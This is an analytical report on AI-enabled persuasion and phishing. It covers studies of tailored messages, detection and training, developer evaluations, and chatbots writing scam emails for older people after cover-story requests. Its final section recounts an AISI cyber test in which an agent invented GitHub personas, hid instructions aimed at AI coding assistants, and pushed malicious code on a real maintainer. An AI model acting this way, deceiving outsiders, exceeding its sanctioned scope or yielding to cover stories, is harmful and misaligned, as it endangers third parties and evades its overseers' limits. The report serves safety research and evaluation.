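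But these experiments may have tested only weak forms of tailoring. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the core of each message and found that GPT-4's personalised messages made largely the same arguments as its general ones, differing mainly in presentation. A persuader who found a different argument for each person might do better. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only microtargeting clearly shifted support for an immigration policy, while general messages were enough to change views on a basic income.

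A model can also tailor its arguments during a conversation without having a profile of the person, for example by answering their objection that a policy would raise taxes. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that gain may have come from extra facts rather than better-chosen ones, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation. Still, people's replies may be more useful than their age or party for working out how to persuade them.

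### Why phishing is different

In the phishing trial at TU Braunschweig, emails that models tailored to their recipients nearly tripled the click rate by the broadest measure, and multiplied it by 1.8 among comparable people. Using personal data increased the average change in opinion by only about 5 percent.

Both can be true because a pretext must be plausible to a particular person, whereas an argument for a basic income, for example, makes sense to anyone who understands the question. A soil chemist could plausibly be invited to speak at a conference on soil chemistry, but a historian will probably delete the same invitation, however well written it is. The attacker therefore needs to know something about the recipient to choose a plausible invitation.

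The chance that someone clicks is roughly the chance that they find the email plausible, multiplied by the chance that they click if they find it plausible. The trial recorded only clicks, so this example uses invented figures for both. Suppose that 29 percent of people who find an email plausible click on it, and that tailoring raises the share who find it plausible from 20 to 36 percent. The click rate would rise from 5.8 to 10.4 percent, the same increase as among comparable staff in the trial, even if the email were no more persuasive to people who already believed it.

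In most opinion experiments, researchers pay people to read the message or talk to the model, so tailoring can't help much by attracting attention. Outside such experiments, attention can matter more than the argument, as the example of basic income, a rarely raised issue, showed. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that their eight strategies for winning signatures differed by only 7.5 points, and they suggest that the main difficulty in persuading people to act may be getting them to engage at all.

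Plausibility is only part of why phishing works. A coworker's name makes the email seem relevant, but it may also help because the recipient trusts that person.

An agent that needs one particular person's approval may need a plausible pretext and a convincing argument. Averages over thousands of people are a poor guide here, because an argument that works on most people may fail on Hanna, and the agent cannot move on to someone else. If she replies that the company has already finished the software change, the agent has to answer that specific objection.

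## Whether recipients notice

People mostly cannot tell whether a model or a person wrote a short message. In some recent tests, they judged the model to be human more often than they did the real person. How well they recognise a deceptive message depends heavily on the message, and the training employers usually provide helps very little. Checks that don't depend on how convincing the text is, such as phoning the supposed sender on a known number, look more promising, although the evidence for them below is mostly indirect.

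### Noticing a machine and noticing a lie

Studies often merge a person's ability to tell that a machine wrote a message with their ability to tell that it is deceptive. Suppose Hanna Virtanen, the invented payroll officer, receives two emails about her company's new software. A support worker at the supplier drafted one with ChatGPT, and everything in it is true. A fraudster wrote the other himself, and its link leads to a copy of the login page. If Hanna could recognise machine-written text perfectly and trusted only human writing, she would reject the honest email and fall for the fraud. Without that ability, she might still reject the fraudster's email because the supplier never sends login links.

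People can also notice a threat and miss the machine, like a student who took an AI agent for a human hacker.

When a sender claims to be a particular person, noticing that a model wrote the messages can help a recipient notice that the identity is false. A recipient who realises that a model is writing all of a consultant's replies within seconds has good reason to doubt that the consultant exists. A single machine-written email is much weaker evidence, because many real consultants use models to draft their emails.

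### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain decisions, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) applies it to employees' reporting of suspicious emails. An employee can report a phishing email (a hit) or fail to report it (a miss), and can report a legitimate email (a false alarm) or leave it alone (a correct rejection).

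If *H* is the share of phishing emails that someone flags and *F* is the share of legitimate emails they flag, their sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and their bias is

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Someone with a *d′* of 0 flags phishing and legitimate emails at the same rate, and a higher *d′* means they are better at telling the two apart. A negative *c* means they lean towards flagging emails, and a positive *c* means they lean towards trusting them.

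In this invented example, an employer sends staff a stern warning about phishing.

| | Phishing emails flagged | Legitimate emails flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| After the warning | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The staff are no better at telling phishing from genuine email, and they now distrust half of the genuine email they receive. If the employer tested them only with phishing emails, it would see detection rise by 15 percentage points and might conclude that they had learned to recognise phishing.

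False alarms matter more in an ordinary inbox, where phishing is rare, as was true for the models that Heiding and colleagues tested as detectors. If phishing again makes up 1 percent of emails, then before the warning the staff would flag about 7 of the 10 phishing emails in every 1,000, along with 305 legitimate ones. Only about 2 percent of the emails they flagged would be phishing. Even a much better reader, who flagged 84 percent of phishing emails and only 2.3 percent of legitimate ones (a *d′* of 3), would be wrong about nearly three in every four emails they flagged.

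Even so, the warning might be worth sending. For every 1,000 emails, it leads staff to catch about 1.5 more phishing emails and to doubt about 190 more genuine ones. If checking each doubted email takes a minute, the warning saves time overall when falling for a phishing email would waste more than about two hours of work. But this assumes that staff can check emails quickly and reliably. If they delete whatever they doubt, they lose about 190 more genuine emails.

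Reports are also an imperfect measure of what people notice. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* points out that an employee may recognize a phishing email and still not report it, perhaps because they assume a colleague will.

### Model-written phishing that looked ordinary

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports a study in which 70 US adults, recruited online, each rated how suspicious five emails seemed. Half saw three phishing emails that models had written from strangers' Instagram posts. The others saw three real phishing emails from an industry collection. Everyone also saw two legitimate emails. Nobody knew the study was about AI. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious).

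| Phishing emails shown | Phishing | Legitimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | 1.61 |

The model-written emails also scored higher than the real phishing emails on all eight measures of quality, including natural language, relevance and the credibility of the sender. The two groups had done about equally well on a short test of phishing knowledge, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

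The difference between the ratings is a rough measure of sensitivity. Participants easily distinguished real phishing from legitimate emails, but not model-written phishing. The statistical test compared the two groups, so it supports the claim that model-written phishing is harder to recognise, but it does not establish that these emails look safer than legitimate ones.

The legitimate emails may also have looked odder than most. They came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and participants would have had little idea what was normal in its old office mail. The researchers had removed the links from all the emails, so participants could not inspect an address that might have revealed the phishing.

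More importantly, the raters were not the people the emails were written for. An email typically contained between 17 and 50 names, places and organisations. The models usually took only one or two details from the person's posts and invented most of the others. Unlike a stranger, the target could often tell which were false. But a correct detail about a recent trip would also mean more to the person who took it. The study is therefore good evidence that clumsy writing no longer gives phishing away, but weaker evidence of how many real targets would fall for it.

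Participants were least suspicious of emails that impersonated someone or followed up on something the target had posted. Threats, romantic approaches and offers of a reward for information were more common among the emails they found most suspicious.

An older study, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), asked people both whether they would fall for a message and who wrote it. Each of 25 participants saw 12 text messages about their own job, hobbies or social media posts. GPT-4 had written half of the messages, and cybersecurity or honours students had written the other half. Participants ranked the messages by how likely they were to click, and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. They learned only afterwards that AI had written at least one of the messages, and then tried to pick out which.

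Recipients identified the author correctly 52 percent of the time, which corresponds to a *d′* of 0.1. They would have clicked on 28 percent of GPT-4's messages and 21 percent of the students', a difference that was not statistically significant. The subject of the message mattered more. They would have clicked on 38 percent of messages about their work, but on fewer than 20 percent of those about hobbies or social media. The students had only 15 minutes to write up to four messages, so the comparison is weak evidence about skilled human attackers.

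### Judges who picked the model

The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures only whether people can recognise a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Undergraduates and paid online workers played 1,023 of these games, which Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025.

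The researchers instructed all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave some the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

Judges knew that exactly one of the two was a machine, so they could not call everyone human. In such a forced choice, sensitivity is *d′* = √2 × *z*(*p*), where *p* is the share of correct choices. The table gives *d′*, calculated from the published results, for the original games and a later set of 15-minute games.

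| Machine | Minutes | Judges took it for the human | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% | −0.86 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 | 56% | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 | 38% | 0.42 |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 | 56% | −0.20 |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 1.36 |

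Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games when it used the persona, double the share without it. Guessing would have produced 50 percent, so the judges must have noticed a real difference between the model and the people and misread it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than many real people do.

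The researchers chose this persona because it did best in a trial of five prompts, so other invented characters might be less convincing. The human partners weren't told to play a slangy 19-year-old, and might have won more often if they had been.

Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants for the 15-minute games, but tripling the time did not make judges reliable. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so the lower figure for GPT-5 may reflect the different model rather than the longer conversation. They gave both language models the persona, so the replication confirms that such models can pass but does not retest how much the persona contributes.

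Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. Judges did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, although this may only show that skilled judges think of such methods. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Few people would send nonsense to a business contact unless they were already suspicious. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, nearly everyone decided that the model was human.

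A later test suggests that writing in a less common language does not protect people either. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones at telling a model from a person, because models are trained on much less Finnish, especially colloquial Finnish. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own instructions for posing as a Finn. In their final decisions, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true accuracy of those who decided could be anywhere from about 35 to 67 percent, so judges may still have a moderate ability to recognise the model.

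In 23 judgements, the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those judgements were correct. Language usually exposes people who imitate members of another group, so this was a sensible clue, but models have made it misleading. Judges did better when they looked for signs of personal memories and feelings or tested the known limits of models. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, an advantage that a fraudster's model would lack.

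### What training changes

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned them to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking, or to one of four kinds of lesson. The lessons were either static or interactive, and either general or about the email the person had just clicked on. Each employee received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023.

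On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 31 percent on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

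The effect was small partly because few people received much training. In a typical month only about a tenth of employees clicked, so the rest saw no lesson. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds. People who completed the interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click on later emails, but Ho and colleagues caution that these people may already have been more careful.

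Another large study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make them more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. In a smaller study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced clicks slightly, but so did emails that merely warned of consequences for failing future tests. This would make sense if training mainly reminds people to be suspicious (a change in bias, in signal detection terms) rather than making them better at telling phishing from legitimate emails (a change in sensitivity). The hospital trial cannot settle this because it recorded clicks on phishing emails but not how staff treated legitimate ones.

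The content of the lesson may still matter. At the university studied in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people who clicked and then saw a training page were an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next simulated email, even after the researchers accounted for some people always being more prone to click. Pages that urged people to report phishing, or that appealed to their emotions, largely removed this effect. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study could compare pages but could not separate the effect of training from the effect of clicking.

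Defenders of training reply that it may lead people to report more phishing even if it barely reduces clicking. Sophos' *Phake phishing* reports a security specialist's criticism that the hospital trial measured only clicks, covered a single organisation and ignored the design and quality of the training. The first two criticisms are fair, but the trial did compare four training designs.

The direct evidence on reporting is mixed. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a research poster on about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37 percent compared with no training. The researchers' full trial, with 12,511 employees, did not confirm this. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, clicking and then seeing a training page raised later reporting by only about 0.8 percentage points. Paying people to report phishing does not seem to make them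 better at detecting it later, based on the rewards tested in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*.

### Checks that do not depend on the text

Employees' reports of suspicious emails can protect an organisation even when most staff notice nothing. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting such emails and found that their combined reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, without creating an unmanageable workload. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study. If 100 people receive the same email and each decides independently whether to report it, the 5.6 percent reporting rate in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* implies a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of them will.

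Tailoring makes recipients' reports of suspicious emails less effective as a defence. If an agent writes a different email to each person, the security team cannot immediately use one report to identify the other emails, although it may still be able to connect them through a shared link or sending address. If the agent writes to only one person, nobody else can report the email.

If Hanna's employer requires her to confirm every change of bank details or similar request through a separate channel, the check doesn't depend on her noticing anything. When the invented consultant writes, she phones the software supplier on the number in its contract and learns that nobody of that name works there. A more convincing email would not help the attacker, who would also have to control the supplier's phone line. The check fails if she calls a number given in the email, or if she asks the friendly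 payroll officer at another utility, whom the same attacker invented.

None of the trials above tested such calls, so the case for them here rests on how they work and on related findings. In the text-message study, 10 of the 25 people mentioned the medium when explaining their choices, mostly as a reason for distrust. One said that their employer would never text them about security. This shows that people can use a rule about channels without judging a message's wording.

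Hearing a human-sounding voice is not enough to protect a recipient. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues told humans from machines with only 73 percent accuracy, though this is better than the results for text. Recipients can protect themselves by calling a number that the attacker does not control.

Hanna could also ask a supposed colleague something that only the two of them know. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with ten years of one researcher's messages could pass as that researcher in conversations with friends. The friends chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to distinguish from guessing. The rules barred questions such as what someone gave as a birthday present, because these would have made the game trivial. Such questions should therefore work well against an ordinary impostor, but less well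 against one who has stolen the colleague's messages. They don't help with a stranger, who shares no history with Hanna.

Some people have no separate channel for checking who they are dealing with. An open-source maintainer, for example, may know contributors only by their account names, and so has to judge the proposed change rather than the person.

A second reviewer helps because the attacker then has to fool two people. The hospital's click rates give a rough idea of the benefit, if clicking stands in for approving a request. On average across the ten emails, 12.6 percent of recipients clicked, and two randomly chosen employees would both have clicked 2.5 percent of the time. For the holiday-policy email, the rate would fall from 31 percent to about 9.5 percent, a smaller proportional drop, so a second reviewer helps least against the most convincing messages.

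These figures apply when neither reviewer knows what the other decided. In practice, the second reviewer often sees that a colleague has already approved the request and may take that as a sign that it is safe. Two reviewers are more useful if they check different things, such as Hanna reading the request while a colleague phones the supplier. If they both just read the request, an agent can write to each of them, and a second tailored email costs only a few cents.

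## What developers test for and what models refuse

Recipients can't be relied on to spot a well-made deception, so it matters what developers test before releasing a model and which requests their models refuse. Google measures how far its models can change people's beliefs and actions. In its largest study, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in about 9 percent of its replies on policy questions without being told to. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of severe risks in 2025. That year, six leading chatbots all wrote phishing emails aimed at older people, in one case after only a polite second request. OpenAI has since reported that its models handle requests for help with fraud more safely. None of the tests below measures how well an agent with an invented identity could deceive a specific person.

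### How developers test persuasion

The most direct method is to have a model talk to real people and compare their opinions and actions with those of a control group, as in the academic experiments on personalised arguments. This measures actual effects on people, but researchers cannot ethically let a model seriously harm participants, so they can only test low-stakes persuasion. The result is also an average, so it does not reliably predict whether Hanna Virtanen, the hypothetical payroll officer, would believe a fake consultant.

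Testing whether one model can persuade another is cheaper than testing on people, and OpenAI has used two games to do this. In one, a model plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into making a payment. In the other, it tries to get the second model to say a secret word without becoming suspicious. Developers can quickly repeat these games with every new model, but a better score may only mean that the model has become better at exploiting its opponent's habits. The results also may not apply to people, since a model playing Hanna has no job to lose and cannot phone the software supplier.

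Some evidence suggests that simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in tests of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with real participants and with a model playing the participant. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated participants, probably because they behaved differently in conversation than the real ones did.

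Other tests count how often a model agrees to attempt harmful persuasion. They measure willingness, not skill, so a model that agrees often could still write unconvincing emails. They also provide little evidence about unprompted deception, because an agent that invents an auditor on its own initiative had no request to refuse.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns comes closer to the work of an agent with several personas. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary, the model runs a whole campaign on simulated social media platforms, where it faces moderators and opponents. One scenario involves discouraging people from voting. Anthropic used a version of the model that had less training to avoid harm, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The test can show whether a model can manage fake supporters, but not whether real people would believe them.

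### Google DeepMind's study in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, of whom 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two fictional investment funds, or chose between two fictional food supplements.

About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people. For the rest, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

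Afterwards, participants stated their views again and had two chances to act on them. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the United Kingdom). The table shows where the model's effect differed significantly from the cards' effect.

| Subject | Beliefs | Signing a petition or asking for advice | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Model more effective, with or without instructions to manipulate | Model more effective, with or without instructions to manipulate | No significant difference |
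| Finance | Model more effective, with or without instructions to manipulate | No significant difference | Model more effective, with or without instructions to manipulate |
| Health | Mixed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the health experiments, the model changed more people's minds than the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Participants found the model repetitive on health, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like user reviews, so the model looked weaker by comparison.

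The researchers had another model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal of winning someone over. The lower figure is evidence of manipulation that was unprompted but still incentivised by that goal. It doesn't measure how often the model deceived, because an appeal to guilt or fear can be truthful.

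Using these tactics more than three times as often made no significant difference to the results on policy. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while those who read attacks on an opposing group were more likely to. But the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so the model may have used guilt on people who were already resisting. The safer conclusion is that developers cannot estimate how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative messages.

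Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. More than half of the comparisons between the United Kingdom and the United States showed no significant difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take an action or commit money, even though fewer became more convinced of their initial view. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and to donate.

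Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country may not predict results in another. That is sensible, but their comparisons between countries pooled the experimental groups rather than measuring each country against its own control group, and the policies differed by country. Indian participants may therefore have been more willing to sign and donate whether or not a model had talked to them.

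The study did not test messages from invented senders or messages based on research about the recipient. In the finance and health experiments, participants believed they were trying out an AI service. The researchers leave highly personalised manipulation to future work.

### What the companies' system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the model's abilities and the risks they tested for. Companies test such different things that readers cannot use the cards to rank their models.

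Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results from an earlier version of the policy experiment, run with 610 people in the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Google found no sign that these tactics made the model more effective and concluded that it was well below the company's threshold for concern. With only a few hundred participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

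Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of its replies were overtly harmful. Other testers checked whether the model would deceive without being told to, and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that such deception could affect users in rare cases, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection.

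OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests and at avoiding harmful actions when it works as an agent, including when someone asks for help with fraud. OpenAI based these tests on difficult conversations with real users and switched off the additional safeguards in its products, so the failure rates would overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use. None of the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concerns the model's ability to persuade people.

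Anthropic included influence operations in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in long conversations about election integrity. That result concerns political misuse and may not carry over to a request for one convincing email to a payroll officer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous abilities, alongside cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction.

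### The Reuters test

Reuters reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. They worked with Fred Heiding, who led the phishing trial with 101 volunteers, to send some of the emails. Reuters published the results in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted.

Grok wrote an email for a fake charity when asked, suggested making it more urgent, and warned against using it in real life. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek mostly refused when reporters made it clear that they wanted to defraud people. All five complied after mild pressure or a cover story, such as needing the email for research or a novel. GPT-5, which OpenAI released around the time of the test, first replied that such an email would be a scam, then wrote three such emails after the reporter asked again politely.

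Cover stories work partly because a chatbot usually cannot check whether a charity exists, so its decision depends heavily on what the user says, and a fraudster can lie. Companies also worry about refusing too many requests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive rules has an advantage in attracting users.

The same model also sometimes gave different answers to the same request. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new session. ChatGPT and Meta AI were similarly inconsistent when someone claiming to be a novelist asked, while Claude and Gemini refused every time. But Gemini turned down one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher and helped another who made a similar request the same day.

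This inconsistency makes an average refusal rate misleading. If a model refuses a request with probability *r* and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − *r*ⁿ.

A model that refuses 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of complying at least once in ten attempts. Even if it refuses 99 percent of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the email. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a series of attempts.

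For the second part of the test, the reporters chose the nine most convincing of several dozen emails from all the chatbots except Gemini. Heiding sent several to each of 108 volunteers, recruited through a retirement community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour.

About 11 percent of the volunteers, roughly 12 people, clicked on a link (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 18 percent). They clicked on links in five of the nine emails, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on links in the emails by ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but the test was not designed to compare chatbots and was too small to do so.

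The 11 percent counts people who clicked on any of several emails, so it is not directly comparable with the click rates in other trials or with the 5.8 percent of simulated phishing emails that, according to the security company Proofpoint, fooled its clients' employees. The volunteers received no ordinary spam for comparison, and the emails addressed older people in general rather than each person individually. The test therefore shows that chatbots' emails can get some older people to click, but not whether tailoring or the use of AI increased the number who did.

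### Whether later models refuse more often

Google retrained Gemini after hearing from Reuters, but did not describe the changes. OpenAI reports that Astra handles fraud requests more safely than its predecessor and is less likely to refuse harmless requests. Improving on both is good evidence of progress, because a model could easily improve on one by getting worse at the other.

It is weaker evidence that the cover stories in the Reuters test would now fail. Astra resists attempts to talk it out of its rules much better than earlier models did, but the fixed set of attempts OpenAI tests covers biology, violence and cyberattacks rather than scams. Repeating the Reuters requests many times on current models would show more clearly whether the cover stories still work.

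People have continued to use newer models for deception. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (February 2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for romance scams and fake legal services. A model that refuses every obvious request for a scam can still carry out most of a scam if the operator splits it into tasks that look harmless, such as the chats in the Chinese dating-app operation.

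### Whether persuasion needs its own threshold

Large developers' safety frameworks list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they must add if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion when it dropped the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

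OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It does not say which of these conditions persuasion fails to meet. To address persuasion, OpenAI relies on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had disappeared even from the list of risks OpenAI was still researching.

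Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google argues that such harm would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself, so it does not recommend the most demanding protections against theft of the model. OpenAI may also have expected the harm to develop slowly when it dropped the category, but Google still tests for the risk.

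The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also covers manipulation. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires companies to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A company that follows the code therefore has to assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out.

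The case against a dedicated threshold is strongest for ordinary scams and political messages. Persuasion is hard to reduce to one score, since Gemini's effect varied so much between finance and health. Changes of opinion often fade, and banks and email providers can limit many fraud losses after a model is released. Small, freely available models wrote the phishing emails at TU Braunschweig, so a threshold at one company would not have prevented them.

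Investigations of misuse usually begin after someone has been deceived, and a payment or a change to widely used software can do damage immediately. Testing before release can reveal unintended changes, such as Gemini 3 Pro's greater use of manipulative tactics. Rules about how customers may use a model are little help when an agent deceives someone without being asked, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

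Google's threshold would probably miss such a case too. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which assumes that a person is directing the model, and it treats misalignment mainly as a threat to human control over AI. An agent that deceives an outsider to finish an ordinary task fits neither category well, and it might need to persuade only one person. The argument for testing is therefore stronger than the argument for this threshold. A more relevant test would give an agent a task where deceiving someone would help but an honest method would also work, and record which method the agent used.

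## Cases in which agents deceived people without being told to

In July 2026, an AI agent taking a hacking test invented several people and used them to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It tailored its messages closely to the maintainer's project, but there is no good evidence that it tailored the invented people to the maintainer. In a later simulation of similar tests, the same model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and five of the seven other models tried at least once. Two agents that approached maintainers in February 2026 are harder to judge, because there is less evidence of what their operators asked them to do.

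### The test and its instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing practice network with a new one.

AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The public does not get the models in this form. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions, only through an invitation-based programme for defensive security work.

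AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the agent's general instructions. These presented the task as a competition and advised the agent, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The agent's summary of the task listed three connected networks as targets and a few internal systems as off limits. It did not mention people outside the exercise. AISI explains that it had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to avoid social engineering.

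In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly told the agent that the intended route to the flag was off limits, which left it little or no chance of succeeding within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but the agent also went beyond the test in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

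| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21 percent of its runs, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are a poor guide to how often it would happen again. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions also came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they do not represent 19 separate decisions to deceive somebody. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) therefore examines one main transcript in depth and discusses the other eight separately.

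### How the agent approached the maintainer

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that, in the most serious run, the agent first tried methods that the rules allowed, but they failed. It then noticed a machine in the practice network contacting GitHub. It searched the site for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and that the machine might download software from. It chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

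The agent read the maintainers' profiles, copied their projects and noted their recent activity. It then created three GitHub accounts. GitHub suspended the first two almost immediately, but the agent used the third to report a bug in one maintainer's program. In the report, it asked the maintainer to run malware that looked like a diagnostic tool. It also hid instructions there for any AI coding assistant that might read the report.

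At first nobody responded. In its notes, the agent described a fallback plan to use its bug report as a pretext for a pull request that would appear to fix the bug but conceal malicious code. It later submitted a malicious pull request.

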